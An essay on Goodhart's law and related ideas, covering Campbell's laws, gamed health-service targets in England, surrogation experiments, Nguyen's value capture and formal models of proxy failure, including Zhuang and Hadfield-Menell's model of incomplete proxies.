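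Over the next twenty years, restatements of Goodhart's law dropped the word "regularity". The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) credited Goodhart with teaching that a statistic that is accurate when used for observation becomes false as soon as people use it for control. Ten years later, Hoskin wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In 1997 Strathern wrote the sentence that people now usually quote as Goodhart's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

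These are different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and inflation. The relationship can collapse even while the bank's count of the money stays accurate. One explanation, which McIntyre (2000) quotes from a popular reference book, is that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset. If savers move money into an account that the official total leaves out, the total is still correct but no longer tracks what people can spend.

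Hoskin and Strathern make a claim about the measure itself and allow no exceptions, whereas Goodhart had written "tend to". Strathern's example works in yet another way. The more people expect students to get an upper second (the second-highest class of British degree), the less it shows which students are better, even if everyone who gets one has earned it honestly.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluations of social programmes. Campbell (2011), in an essay that first appeared in 1976, states two "pessimistic laws" about the numbers that governments use to make decisions. The more governments rely on an indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to corrupt the activity it was supposed to monitor.

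Campbell illustrates both laws with police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that the police solve. Under pressure to raise the rate, some officers delayed recording complaints until they had solved them, which corrupted the figure. The pressure also corrupted justice in the courts, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher who studied this believed many such confessions were false.

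Campbell admits that most of this evidence is anecdotal. But he also offers a comparison from Chicago, where officials took elaborate precautions against fraud in elections and very few in the census. People there trusted the census and suspected the vote count, and Campbell thinks they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

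The conflation is almost explicit in one of his cases. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test. They may have been right about their contract, but their defense was absurd as an account of what the children needed, and most people thought the episode a scandal.

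### Targets and terror in the English health service

Bevan and Hood had much better data. From 2001 the English Department of Health gave each public health care organisation an annual star rating, a single score that summarised about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor ratings were more likely to lose their jobs, and the government published the ratings to shame them. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt it, so they offer a rough comparison with England.

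The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were using the departments. At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost nobody had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

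The ambulance figures suggest why this happened. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40 per cent. The government made this a key target in the star ratings for 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. The target had existed for years before performance jumped, so the rewards and penalties seem to have caused most of the improvement.

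Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. A graph of honestly recorded times should tail off unevenly after the first few minutes. In the suspect services it had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that someone had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. Services also disagreed about which emergencies were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls in that category, and others more than 50 per cent.

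Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. Another target required hospitals to provide a bed within twelve hours for anyone who needed emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this is probably an underestimate.

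It's hard to say how much of the improvement was real. In 2002–03, 139 of the 158 acute hospital trusts officially saw 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent. The survey figure rose too, by eight points, so the staff probably hadn't invented the whole improvement. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed their targets. These were scattered inquiries, because nobody had audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood conclude that they don't know how far gaming offset the gains.

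Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets depends on two assumptions. One is synecdoche, a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. A government that relies on targets lets the measured part of health care stand for all of it. Some of the things it cares about most have good measures, which managers can read like dials. Many have only rough measures, which Bevan and Hood, borrowing a comparison, liken to tin openers because they open up questions to investigate. Others have no usable data. The government has to assume that the things it has no data on, and all the work outside its priorities, don't matter, and that the measures it does have are good enough.

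The eye patients' follow-up appointments were among the parts of care without targets. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. As with Koretz's 40-word vocabulary test, using a part to judge the whole becomes riskier when the stakes are high, because staff can move their effort from the parts without targets to the parts with them.

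Their other assumption is that most staff won't game the system. Bevan and Hood describe "saints", who report their own failures, and "honest triers", who don't volunteer their failures but don't manipulate the figures. St George's, a hospital trust, acted as a saint when it twice reported bad runs in its own heart and lung transplant programme and stopped the operations. There are also "reactive gamers", who share the government's goals but will game a target if they have reason and opportunity, and a few "rational maniacs", who don't share those goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. Even if most staff start out honest, they may see gamers rewarded and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

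Synecdoche is not quite the mistake that Hume complained about. It is a question of fact whether waiting times are a fair sample of a hospital's work, and whether they will remain one after managers start targeting them. Better evidence could have corrected a minister's mistake about either, but no amount of evidence about waiting times could supply a missing premise about what hospitals ought to do.

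### Thermostats and smallpox

Dan Davies, who writes about economics and management, thinks Strathern's sentence can't be true as it stands. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, he points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. If a government wants to eliminate smallpox, the number of infections is a very good measure of whether it is succeeding. Goodhart himself advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, as Davies adds in a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, so he can hardly have been against targets in general.

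On this reading, the law applies to intermediate quantities, which people target because they believe these are related to something they care about. The economist Scott Sumner reads it the same way in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, taking it to mean that when a central bank adopts an intermediate target, the relationship between that target and the bank's real goal will break down. Goodhart considers the same distinction in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (1992), where he discusses whether a central bank should use interest rates to restrain inflation directly or should still aim at something intermediate, such as a measure of the money supply.

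So Davies is right about what Goodhart meant, but even when the target is the real thing, people can still manipulate how it is measured. A reader replied to the later post that nobody can count smallpox cases, only the cases that someone detects or reports. An official could reduce detected cases by testing less, and reported cases by frightening the people who report them. People can tamper even with a thermostat, since a tenant who wants more heat can drape a cold, wet cloth over the sensor.

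Waiting times also pose a problem for Davies. A shorter wait is part of what patients want from a hospital, not merely an intermediate quantity, yet ambulance services appear to have recorded false times. Davies can consistently reply that inaccurate measurement is a separate problem from Goodhart's law, since he accepts that people game systems in many ways the law doesn't cover. But then much of what went wrong in the English health service comes under Campbell's laws rather than Goodhart's.

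The thermostat is also less of a problem for Campbell's laws than for Strathern's sentence, because they concern how heavily people rely on a number for social decisions, and nobody's career depends on the temperature in the hall. Strathern's sentence is false if it is meant to cover every target, but it is a good warning about targets that someone has a reason to manipulate.

### The error and the prediction

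The thermostat is also a counterexample to the strong form of Hoskin's claim. It shows that the room is at 17 degrees, and the householder has set it to 20, so one device displays both the current temperature and the target. But she chose 20 because she was cold. She didn't infer it from the reading of 17 or from the quality of the thermometer.

The remaining thesis is that people often treat the soundness of a measure as a reason to raise the number. This is an error in reasoning, whatever its consequences. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are predictions about how people behave once a target is set. The error can occur without the predicted behaviour, and the behaviour without the error.

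Suppose a town council counts its park benches every year and finds 140 three years running. A councillor complains that a figure which never goes up is a poor performance, so the council votes to have 154. This is a very pure case of mistaking what is measured for what is good, since nobody has asked whether anyone in the town lacks a place to sit. A year later there are 154 benches, as anyone can check by walking round the parks. The count is still as good a measure of benches as it ever was, but the council has spent money on benches it had no reason to buy.

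Suppose a health minister argues that long waits leave people in pain, that hospitals could shorten them by operating on Saturdays, and that this would do more good than anything else she could buy with the money. She sets a maximum wait on these grounds and dismisses managers who exceed it. She has supplied every premise her argument needs, including the normative ones. Some managers will still be tempted to alter their waiting lists. Bevan and Hood cite an audit which found that nine English trusts had done so "inappropriately", affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The minister may have expected this and decided that the shorter waits would be worth it.

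The spike at eight minutes is therefore poor evidence that anyone in government had confused facts with values. Ministers had good reasons to want ambulances to arrive quickly. If someone had asked the town council for its reasons, it might never have bought the benches. But the minister could have given excellent reasons for her target, and a manager afraid of losing his job might still have changed the dates.

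## How people come to value the metric itself

A hospital manager who changes the dates on a waiting list to save his job knows that the patients are still waiting. If the health minister judged him on infection rates instead, he would probably soon stop thinking about waiting lists. But some people come to care about a number even when nobody rewards them for it. In Voyles's *Making your numbers* (2023), the accounting professor Bill Tayler says he gets really excited when a child of his comes home with straight As, although a closer look might show that the classes are too easy and that he should be more pleased with Bs in harder ones.

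Tayler has studied this reaction for years and evidently has it anyway.

### Surrogation in the laboratory

Choi, Hecht and Tayler introduced the word "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012) for people's tendency to act as though a measure were the construct it represents. They were writing about managers. If a company uses a survey score as a proxy for customer satisfaction, a manager who surrogates treats a higher score as if it were greater satisfaction, and may turn down a plan that would please customers in ways the survey doesn't measure.

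One psychological explanation is Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge whether a change will please customers may instead judge whether it will raise the survey score, and assume that this answers both questions.

Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would surrogate, or treat a measure as if it were the strategic aim it represents, more when a firm paid them on one measure of that aim than when it paid them on several. Two experiments supported this. This is probably because several measures sometimes conflict. If customer survey scores and complaints both rise, the manager has to think about what both numbers are for.

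In a later study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers surrogated less if they had helped select the strategy. To their surprise, they did not find that deliberating about the strategy helped, although deliberation is a large part of choosing. They conclude that involvement in the choice appears both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong as a general claim, because their own earlier experiments had reduced surrogation by changing how managers were rewarded. Not finding an effect of deliberation also doesn't show that there is none. Still, a school board that invites head teachers to discuss its reading strategy, and then picks one without them, may reduce surrogation less than it hopes.

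Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested the effect of pay with a different task. Eighty online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined that they ran the water treatment plant of the fictional Sparky City. The plant wanted to cut costs, and a consultant had proposed nine alternative treatments. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range but might lower its quality, which could seriously affect residents who were very old, very young or already ill. Each participant picked one, and Akinyele counted a higher-numbered choice as more surrogation. Half the participants received a fixed 100,000 "lira", worth five dollars. The others earned 20 per cent of whatever their choice saved the plant.

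The average choice was 4.56 under fixed pay and 6.98 under the bonus, a large gap of about one standard deviation. The experiment also varied the organisation's culture. Half the participants read that the city council was rigid about saving money, and half that it was flexible and would listen to the consultant's warnings. The average choice was 6.03 in the rigid group and 5.58 in the flexible group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.345), and culture didn't change the effect of pay either. But 40 people per description may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

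It isn't clear that the participants who were offered the bonus had lost sight of anything, since a bigger saving meant more money for them. Someone who felt for the elderly residents of Sparky City would have made the same choice if they remembered that the residents were fictional and the bonus was real money.

Akinyele gives the example of lecturers who raise marks near the end of term to get better evaluations from their students, and says they have surrogated the evaluations for effective teaching. Some of these lecturers surely know that generous marking doesn't improve their teaching. Defining surrogation as "acting as though" the measure were the construct fails to distinguish them from a lecturer who sincerely believes that high evaluations are what good teaching is. If the university stopped using evaluations in promotions, the cynical lecturers would change their marking at once,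 while the sincere one would go on trying to please students.

Experiments without a bonus are therefore better evidence of a change in how people think. *Surrogation*, a later study, found that the presence of a measure is enough to make managers surrogate, even with no pay attached. It also supports the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than not surrogating. Tayler similarly tells Voyles that incentives make surrogation worse, but that people will focus on a number once they understand someone is collecting it.

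*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* looked for signs of this in brain scans. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active when people processed phrases about measures than when they processed phrases about strategies. Regions that respond less to concrete words showed the opposite pattern. People may therefore process "survey score" somewhat like a concrete word such as "table", and "customer satisfaction" somewhat like an abstract word such as "justice". More brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation. The researchers take this as support for the idea that thinking harder reduces surrogation. That seems plausible, but an association like this can't show that telling managers to slow down would help.

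Changing the measurement system may reduce surrogation in some conditions. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes a hypothetical car company that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model, so its staff keep adding gadgets and neglect everything else that innovation involves. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports an experiment on this kind of decision, in which a more flexible measurement system lowered surrogation when the business environment was changing more and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

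Writers on surrogation often cite the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank used the number of accounts each customer held as a proxy for loyalty, and some employees opened accounts for customers without their permission. According to Voyles, this cost the bank $3.7 billion in fines. NC State's *Preventing metrics from replacing your strategy* concludes that firms should involve staff in strategy, avoid tying metrics closely to pay and use more than one metric, as Wells Fargo now does. This advice is sensible, but the employees who opened the accounts are poor examples of surrogation, because they knew the customers hadn't asked for them. If anyone at the bank surrogated, it was an executive who saw the number of accounts rising and believed that customers were becoming more loyal.

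### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in people whose own values change, unlike a manager who confuses a survey score with customer satisfaction but cares deeply about neither. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they put walking first because they had a clear figure for it and none for art or friendship, not because they had decided it mattered more.

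He calls this value capture, and it has three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. The agent is in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified, standardised or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant part of life.

The "agent" can be a person or a group. The word "unmodified" matters because nearly everyone gets values from other people. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, but over the years he worked out for himself what thrilled him in it, so the friend's taste didn't capture his. The conditions don't require force or ignorance. Someone who buys a Fitbit hoping the step count will take over her decisions about exercise still meets all three conditions if the count does take over.

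People can also come to value a metric without making a bad argument. The superintendent with the index card tried to infer a target from a measurement, and a critic could point to the missing premise. John and Shelley may never have inferred anything, so showing them that "I have taken 6,000 steps" doesn't entail "I ought to take 4,000 more" probably wouldn't have persuaded them to go to the opera.

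Capture can happen before or after a person has formed their own values. In replacement cases, the metric displaces a value the person already has, as when a student enters graduate school for love of wisdom and leaves wanting publications in highly ranked journals. In shortcut cases, people haven't yet worked out what they want, and a ready-made standard saves them the slow and sometimes painful work of finding out. A shortcut may be harder to detect because the person has no earlier value to remember and miss.

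People who adopt a metric don't always change how they talk about their values. An academic may still say, sincerely, that she cares about truth and understanding. But to judge whether an article succeeded, she looks up its citations and the journal's rank, and she writes more articles like the ones that did well. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric now determines how she applies her value in particular cases, though she still states it the same way. He suspects it is as common as the wholesale kind, in which people who chose a career for joy come to care only about the money, and say so.

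A head teacher in the reading district might have said for twenty years that she wants children to love books. If someone asks how this year went and she answers "68, up from 65", with nothing to add, this is probably value capture, even if she would still say on a survey that she wants them to love books. Value capture comes closest to surrogation here, because she uses the score as her test of whether children love books.

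### Law schools and the Human Development Index

Nguyen treats whether value capture happens as an empirical question, and takes most of his evidence from other people's research. His favourite study, by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, looked at what happened after the magazine US News & World Report began ranking American law schools.

Before the rankings, by their account, applicants often read about a school's mission, visited it and talked to people there. Some schools concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law, and some on serving local communities or under-represented groups, so choosing one pushed applicants to think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking depends most on incoming students' grades and admission test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. A school that kept to an unusual mission tended to fall in the rankings, and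 then lost donations and student interest. Most schools gave up their old missions and worked on their rank.

Nguyen accepts that perverse incentives could explain what the schools' administrators did even if their own values never changed. A dean who still believed in serving the neighbourhood, for example, might have chased a higher rank to keep the school open. Nguyen's evidence for value capture is that most applicants in the online discussions Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to care about the rankings directly. They assumed that the point was to get into the "best" school, by which they meant the highest ranked.

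Employers also care about rankings, and Nguyen grants that some applicants were only responding to that. It must be hard to tell which ones from an online discussion, since "go to the highest-ranked school that will take you" might be a person's whole idea of a good education or just career advice. A clearer test would be an applicant who has a place at a lower-ranked school that suits her better and leads to the same jobs. If she still picks the higher-ranked school and her only reason is its rank, the ranking has captured her. Many applicants are probably shortcut cases, because people in their early twenties often have no settled view of legal education for a ranking to replace.

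The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. According to Nguyen, who draws on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind the index published it with a long report on how complicated quality of life is, and clearly described the ranking as a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report. Governments around the world became very keen to improve their position, although no concrete reward depended on it.

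People can chase a score without an official reward, and a warning from its creators isn't enough to stop them. Both points fit the experiment in which managers surrogated on a measure that had no effect on their pay. It is less clear that governments came to value the score for itself. A minister whose country drops six places will face criticism from the opposition and the newspapers, and avoiding embarrassment is an incentive even without a formal rule. Governments might also have done some good while climbing the table, if they climbed by improving people's lives. The case shows that a published number can change what governments do without money or threats, but the law school applicants are better evidence that people can adopt a number as their own standard.

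### What captured people give up

Many people feel there is something dreadful about John and Shelley's holiday, but it is surprisingly hard to say what. They bought the Fitbits themselves. They presumably walked more. An earlier version of Nguyen's paper argued that capture violates autonomy, but he dropped that argument after reading philosophers who stress how much even autonomous people owe to their social surroundings. He leaves open whether someone could repair it. The argument he now defends concerns how well a value fits the person who holds it, and it goes roughly like this:

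1. People's lives go better when they adjust their values in the light of what it is like to live by them.
2. The details that matter for this adjustment are best known to the person, or the small group, concerned.
3. An institution's metric has to work for many people in different circumstances, so it leaves those details out, and individuals can't alter it.
4. So people who adopt such a metric unchanged as their own value will tend to have a value that fits them badly.

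Nguyen relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people discover specific goals by trying them out and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the difficulty scale, like most beginners, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them delicately and with control, and he came home from his trips rested and happy. He couldn't have learned from the difficulty scale that this suited him, and climbers who thrive on the scale would have learned something else.

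Line 3 draws on the history of measurement. People in England once measured land in hides, the amount needed to support an average family. The historian Theodore Porter, whom Nguyen follows here, points out that this was useful because a king who gave every soldier a hide would give each of them a living, whereas ten acres apiece might leave one with a rich valley and another with scrub. But a hide was smaller where the soil was better, and only local people knew how large each one was. Officials in a distant capital couldn't administer land that way, so central governments came to prefer the acre, which is the same size everywhere.

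University grades have the same advantage over written comments. A teacher can tailor comments to a nursing student or a future journalist, but an admissions officer can't sort them in a spreadsheet.

This can happen without anyone having bad intentions. A charity with branches in forty countries needs figures that mean the same in all of them. Nguyen argues that a better metric wouldn't solve the problem, because the institution would still need it to be standard and stable, and those features make it a poor fit for a particular climber or a small college. Consenting to the metric doesn't improve the fit. He compares it to clicking "agree" on a software licence, where customers can accept or refuse the whole package but can't change a clause. John and Shelley chose their Fitbits freely but had no say in what a Fitbit counts.

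Capture has real benefits, and Nguyen doesn't claim that it is always wrong. It motivates people. Fitbits do seem to get their owners walking, and many owners buy them because their willpower has failed. Capture also makes life clearer. Players of a game have the relief of knowing exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done it, and a metric brings some of that relief to a career or a hobby. Finally, capture makes it easier to justify what we do, because anyone can understand 10,000 steps, while it is hard to explain to a stranger why climbing feels wonderful and running doesn't.

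All of this comes from the same standardisation that causes the harm. A woman who credits herself with 3,000 steps for a good swim has a better measure of her exercise, but she can no longer compare her total with her friends' totals. Clarity can also mislead. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a statement that is easy to take in, even when the only difference is a more legible font. Nguyen suggests that the same effect applies to numbers because they are so familiar. If so, people will trust a ranking partly because it is easy to read, even though that is no evidence that it is a good guide.

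The argument is convincing about education, careers and exercise, where what suits people varies a great deal. It is weaker where experience is a bad guide. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a patient who adjusted her target according to how she felt would do worse than one who accepted her doctor's standard figure. The argument also depends on the assumption that people would otherwise reflect on their values and refine them. Some people would instead be inactive, and for them a crude goal of 10,000 steps may be a large improvement.

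Nguyen can accept much of this, since he calls capture a trade-off and thinks people see its benefits more clearly than its drawbacks. He proposes "value federalism", by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. Cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates need a target that millions of people share, and this justifies losing some local detail. There is little benefit in millions of people sharing a precise idea of fitness or good music.

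Even a group that sets its own target faces this problem. In a lightly fictionalised example from his university, Nguyen describes humanities staff who wanted to protect their departments and agreed to push for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work in new appointments, but nobody could track creativity over several years, so it didn't go on the list. He calls it "value swamping" when shared targets that people helped to write come to dominate their own values. The two targets were reasonable demands to take to a university administration, but a professor who began to judge the department by them alone would have forgotten about creativity without anyone outside making her do so.

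### Using a proxy without being captured

People need simple goals. Nguyen imagines wanting to be healthy and fit, meaning that he feels good in his body, can manage complicated physical tasks and loses the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop. That goal doesn't help him decide what to do at seven in the morning, so he puts on a Fitbit and aims for steps. After a few months, he asks whether he is happier and whether his body works better. If so, he carries on. If the answer is mixed, he might add other goals, and if it is no, he gives up the step count and tries something else.

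He doesn't count this controlled use of a proxy as capture, because the person still decides by the fuller value. The same goes for an applicant who wants to work for immigration reform and knows that a well-known law school would give her influence. She pays attention to the rankings, but will accept a lower-ranked school that teaches the work she wants to do.

Someone who uses a proxy this way may behave for weeks exactly like someone whom the metric has captured. Both get off the bus two stops early to add steps. In cases of application capture, they may also describe their values in the same words. The difference is whether they review the proxy using other evidence. An academic who counts citations may stop every January to ask whether her work is advancing human understanding, then look up her citations and conclude that it is. Her review can't restrain the proxy unless she also checks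 something else, such as whether anyone learned something from her article. Someone who counts steps could check whether her knees hurt.

Good intentions at the start don't seem to do much to stop people from valuing the metric itself. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal. The surrogation experiments suggest a few things that might slow this down, such as following several measures and having a real part in choosing the aim, but a manager's decision in an experiment is very different from wearing the same watch for ten years.

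Dropping the proxy is also much easier for some people than for others. Anyone can take off a Fitbit, but the head teacher can't drop the spring test, because the district will go on ranking her school by it. She can still keep the score at what Nguyen calls "emotional arm's length", by quoting it in her reports to the board but judging her lessons by listening to children read. If the lessons that raise the score are making the children worse readers, she will then find out, though perhaps only after they have wasted a year practising on short passages.

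## What happens to the goal when a proxy is maximised

The lessons that raised the head teacher's score may have made her pupils worse readers, better readers, or neither. Neth asks when maximising a proxy leads to the bad outcome, called proxy failure, which can happen even if nobody reasons badly. The effect on the goal depends on how the proxy relates to it and on how hard people try to maximise the proxy.

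### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures into four kinds, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure occurs whenever someone selects on a noisy measure. On the spring test, each extra point of score predicts 0.64 of a point of reading. A girl who scores 82, which is 20 points above the average, therefore probably reads about 13 points better than average, and the other 7 points come from luck and technique. She is still likely to read better than a girl who scored 75, so the district isn't wrong to choose its top scorers, but it will expect too much of them.

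Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. An engineer who had learned from ordinary days how its readings relate to damage would badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

In causal failure, someone changes the measure by some means other than advancing the goal, as the father did when he held the thermometer under the cold tap. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills does something similar. Two tests that used to rank pupils similarly may then do so less closely, because she has changed one of the things that made pupils do well on both.

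Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. In a story from colonial India, which may be a legend, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which criticises an earlier version of this list, complains that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. Both complaints seem fair. The relationships between money and income that Goodhart described broke down, whereas the girl's 0.64 stays the same however many high scorers the district picks. But the distinction between regressional and extremal failure is useful in practice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats regressional error as the easiest to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can adjust for the noise.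 Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the data come from the range where the measure still worked.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a common case in which the proxy omits some of what matters. They were thinking of people who give instructions to AI systems, but Neth applies the model to schools and university departments too. It has five parts:

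- The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters.
- True utility depends on all the features, and more of any feature is better.
- Proxy utility depends on only some of them.
- Resources are limited. Every feature costs something, and a state is feasible only if its total cost stays within a limit.
- Each feature has a lower bound, below which it can't fall.

Neth works through a case with two features, happiness and beauty. For the district, let x be the skills on the spring test and y the pupils' inclination to pick up a book. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further point of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The district does best by dividing its resources equally, so that 2^x = 2^y = 10. Each feature is then about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

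Suppose the district starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and maximises x alone. It uses 16 of its 20 units of resources at the start, so it can first raise x with the other 4. After that, it has to take resources away from y.

| What the district does | x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spends its spare resources on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Takes some resources from y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
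| Takes more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Takes all it can | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, and stopping at the second row would have been nearly optimal. By the end, the district gives up two points of y to gain the last quarter of a point of x.

If the district had started at (2, 2), worth 4, the same final state would have been a small improvement. A district at (2, 2) uses only 8 of its 20 units, so pursuing even a crude target puts some of the rest to use. It would gain far more by aiming at both features.

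Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the drop in y to zero follows from a general result. If the process of maximising the proxy settles on some state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. If one omitted feature were still above its bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly, which would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged. It could then raise the proxy by using those resources on a feature that the proxy includes, so the process would not have reached the maximum.

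Neth points out that this proof never uses the assumption that true utility rises with every feature, so it also covers a proxy that merely correlates with the goal. If the district counted library loans instead, and loans and reading competed for the same resources, maximising loans would drive reading to its minimum, no matter how closely the two were correlated before.

The theorem describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes to get there. It also assumes that the optimiser controls every feature. A school controls only part of a child's day, and a parent who reads with the child at bedtime may keep y well above zero whatever happens to the timetable. Neth accepts that lack of control might prevent proxy failure but thinks it unwise to count on this.

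### When is the minimum a loss?

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of resources produces twice as much utility when spent on y as on x, so maximising the proxy leads to the best plan, which is to spend everything on y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such cases with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of utility, the states that are at least that good and within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or push utility below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided that some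 omitted feature has a low enough lower bound.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because of the proviso about lower bounds. The district's case satisfies Compactness, yet a district that starts at (2, 2) gains from maximising x, because y can't fall below zero. If y could fall to −5, which might mean that pupils came to hate books, the district would end with x at about 4.32 and true utility at −0.68. Compactness shows that maximising the proxy would be disastrous if things could get bad enough, but it doesn't show that they can.

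Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true utility that has a floor. Suppose the board rates states on a scale from 0 to 1, using a formula that ranks them exactly as x + y does. Every state the cost limit allows now has a utility of at least 0, and without the lower bounds the set of those states is unbounded. So Compactness fails, even though maximising x still takes the district from (3, 3) to a worse state, as it did before.

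Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in any feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. This holds in the district's case, because the best state has y at 3.32. Together with the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy will never produce the best state, but it leaves open whether the result is better or worse than the starting point.

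If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. The condition requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The best the district can do with y at zero is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

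Neth gives the example of a department that measures research success by counting publications. Its members might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them. But if they let significance fall to nothing and publish many variations on one paper, no number of publications would make up for the loss, and the department's research would be worse than before it started counting.

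Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem shows that the omitted features end at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. This isn't really a fault, because Actual Balance is an explicit judgement about what the omitted features are worth, the kind of normative premise that the superintendent's index card lacked.

The model also gives a rough estimate of the value of measuring the whole target. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the true utility of the best state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. For the district this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If learning about y and accounting for it would use up less than 2.4 in utility, the district should do it, even if it started at (2, 2) and maximising the score would have raised true utility.

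### When the proxy is the goal plus an error

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a case that, unlike this model, involves chance, because the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error. Someone keeps only the candidates with the highest M. These could be job applicants, research papers or versions of a computer program. Keeping the top 1 per cent instead of the top 10 per cent counts as optimising harder.

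The result depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often extreme values occur. Height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail, since one billionaire in a stadium may own more than everyone else there combined.

Suppose first that the goal and the error both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), which has a light tail. This is the regressional case again, and it is harmless because the more selective people are, the better the candidates they get, without limit. Among the candidates they keep, the correlation between M and G shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly.

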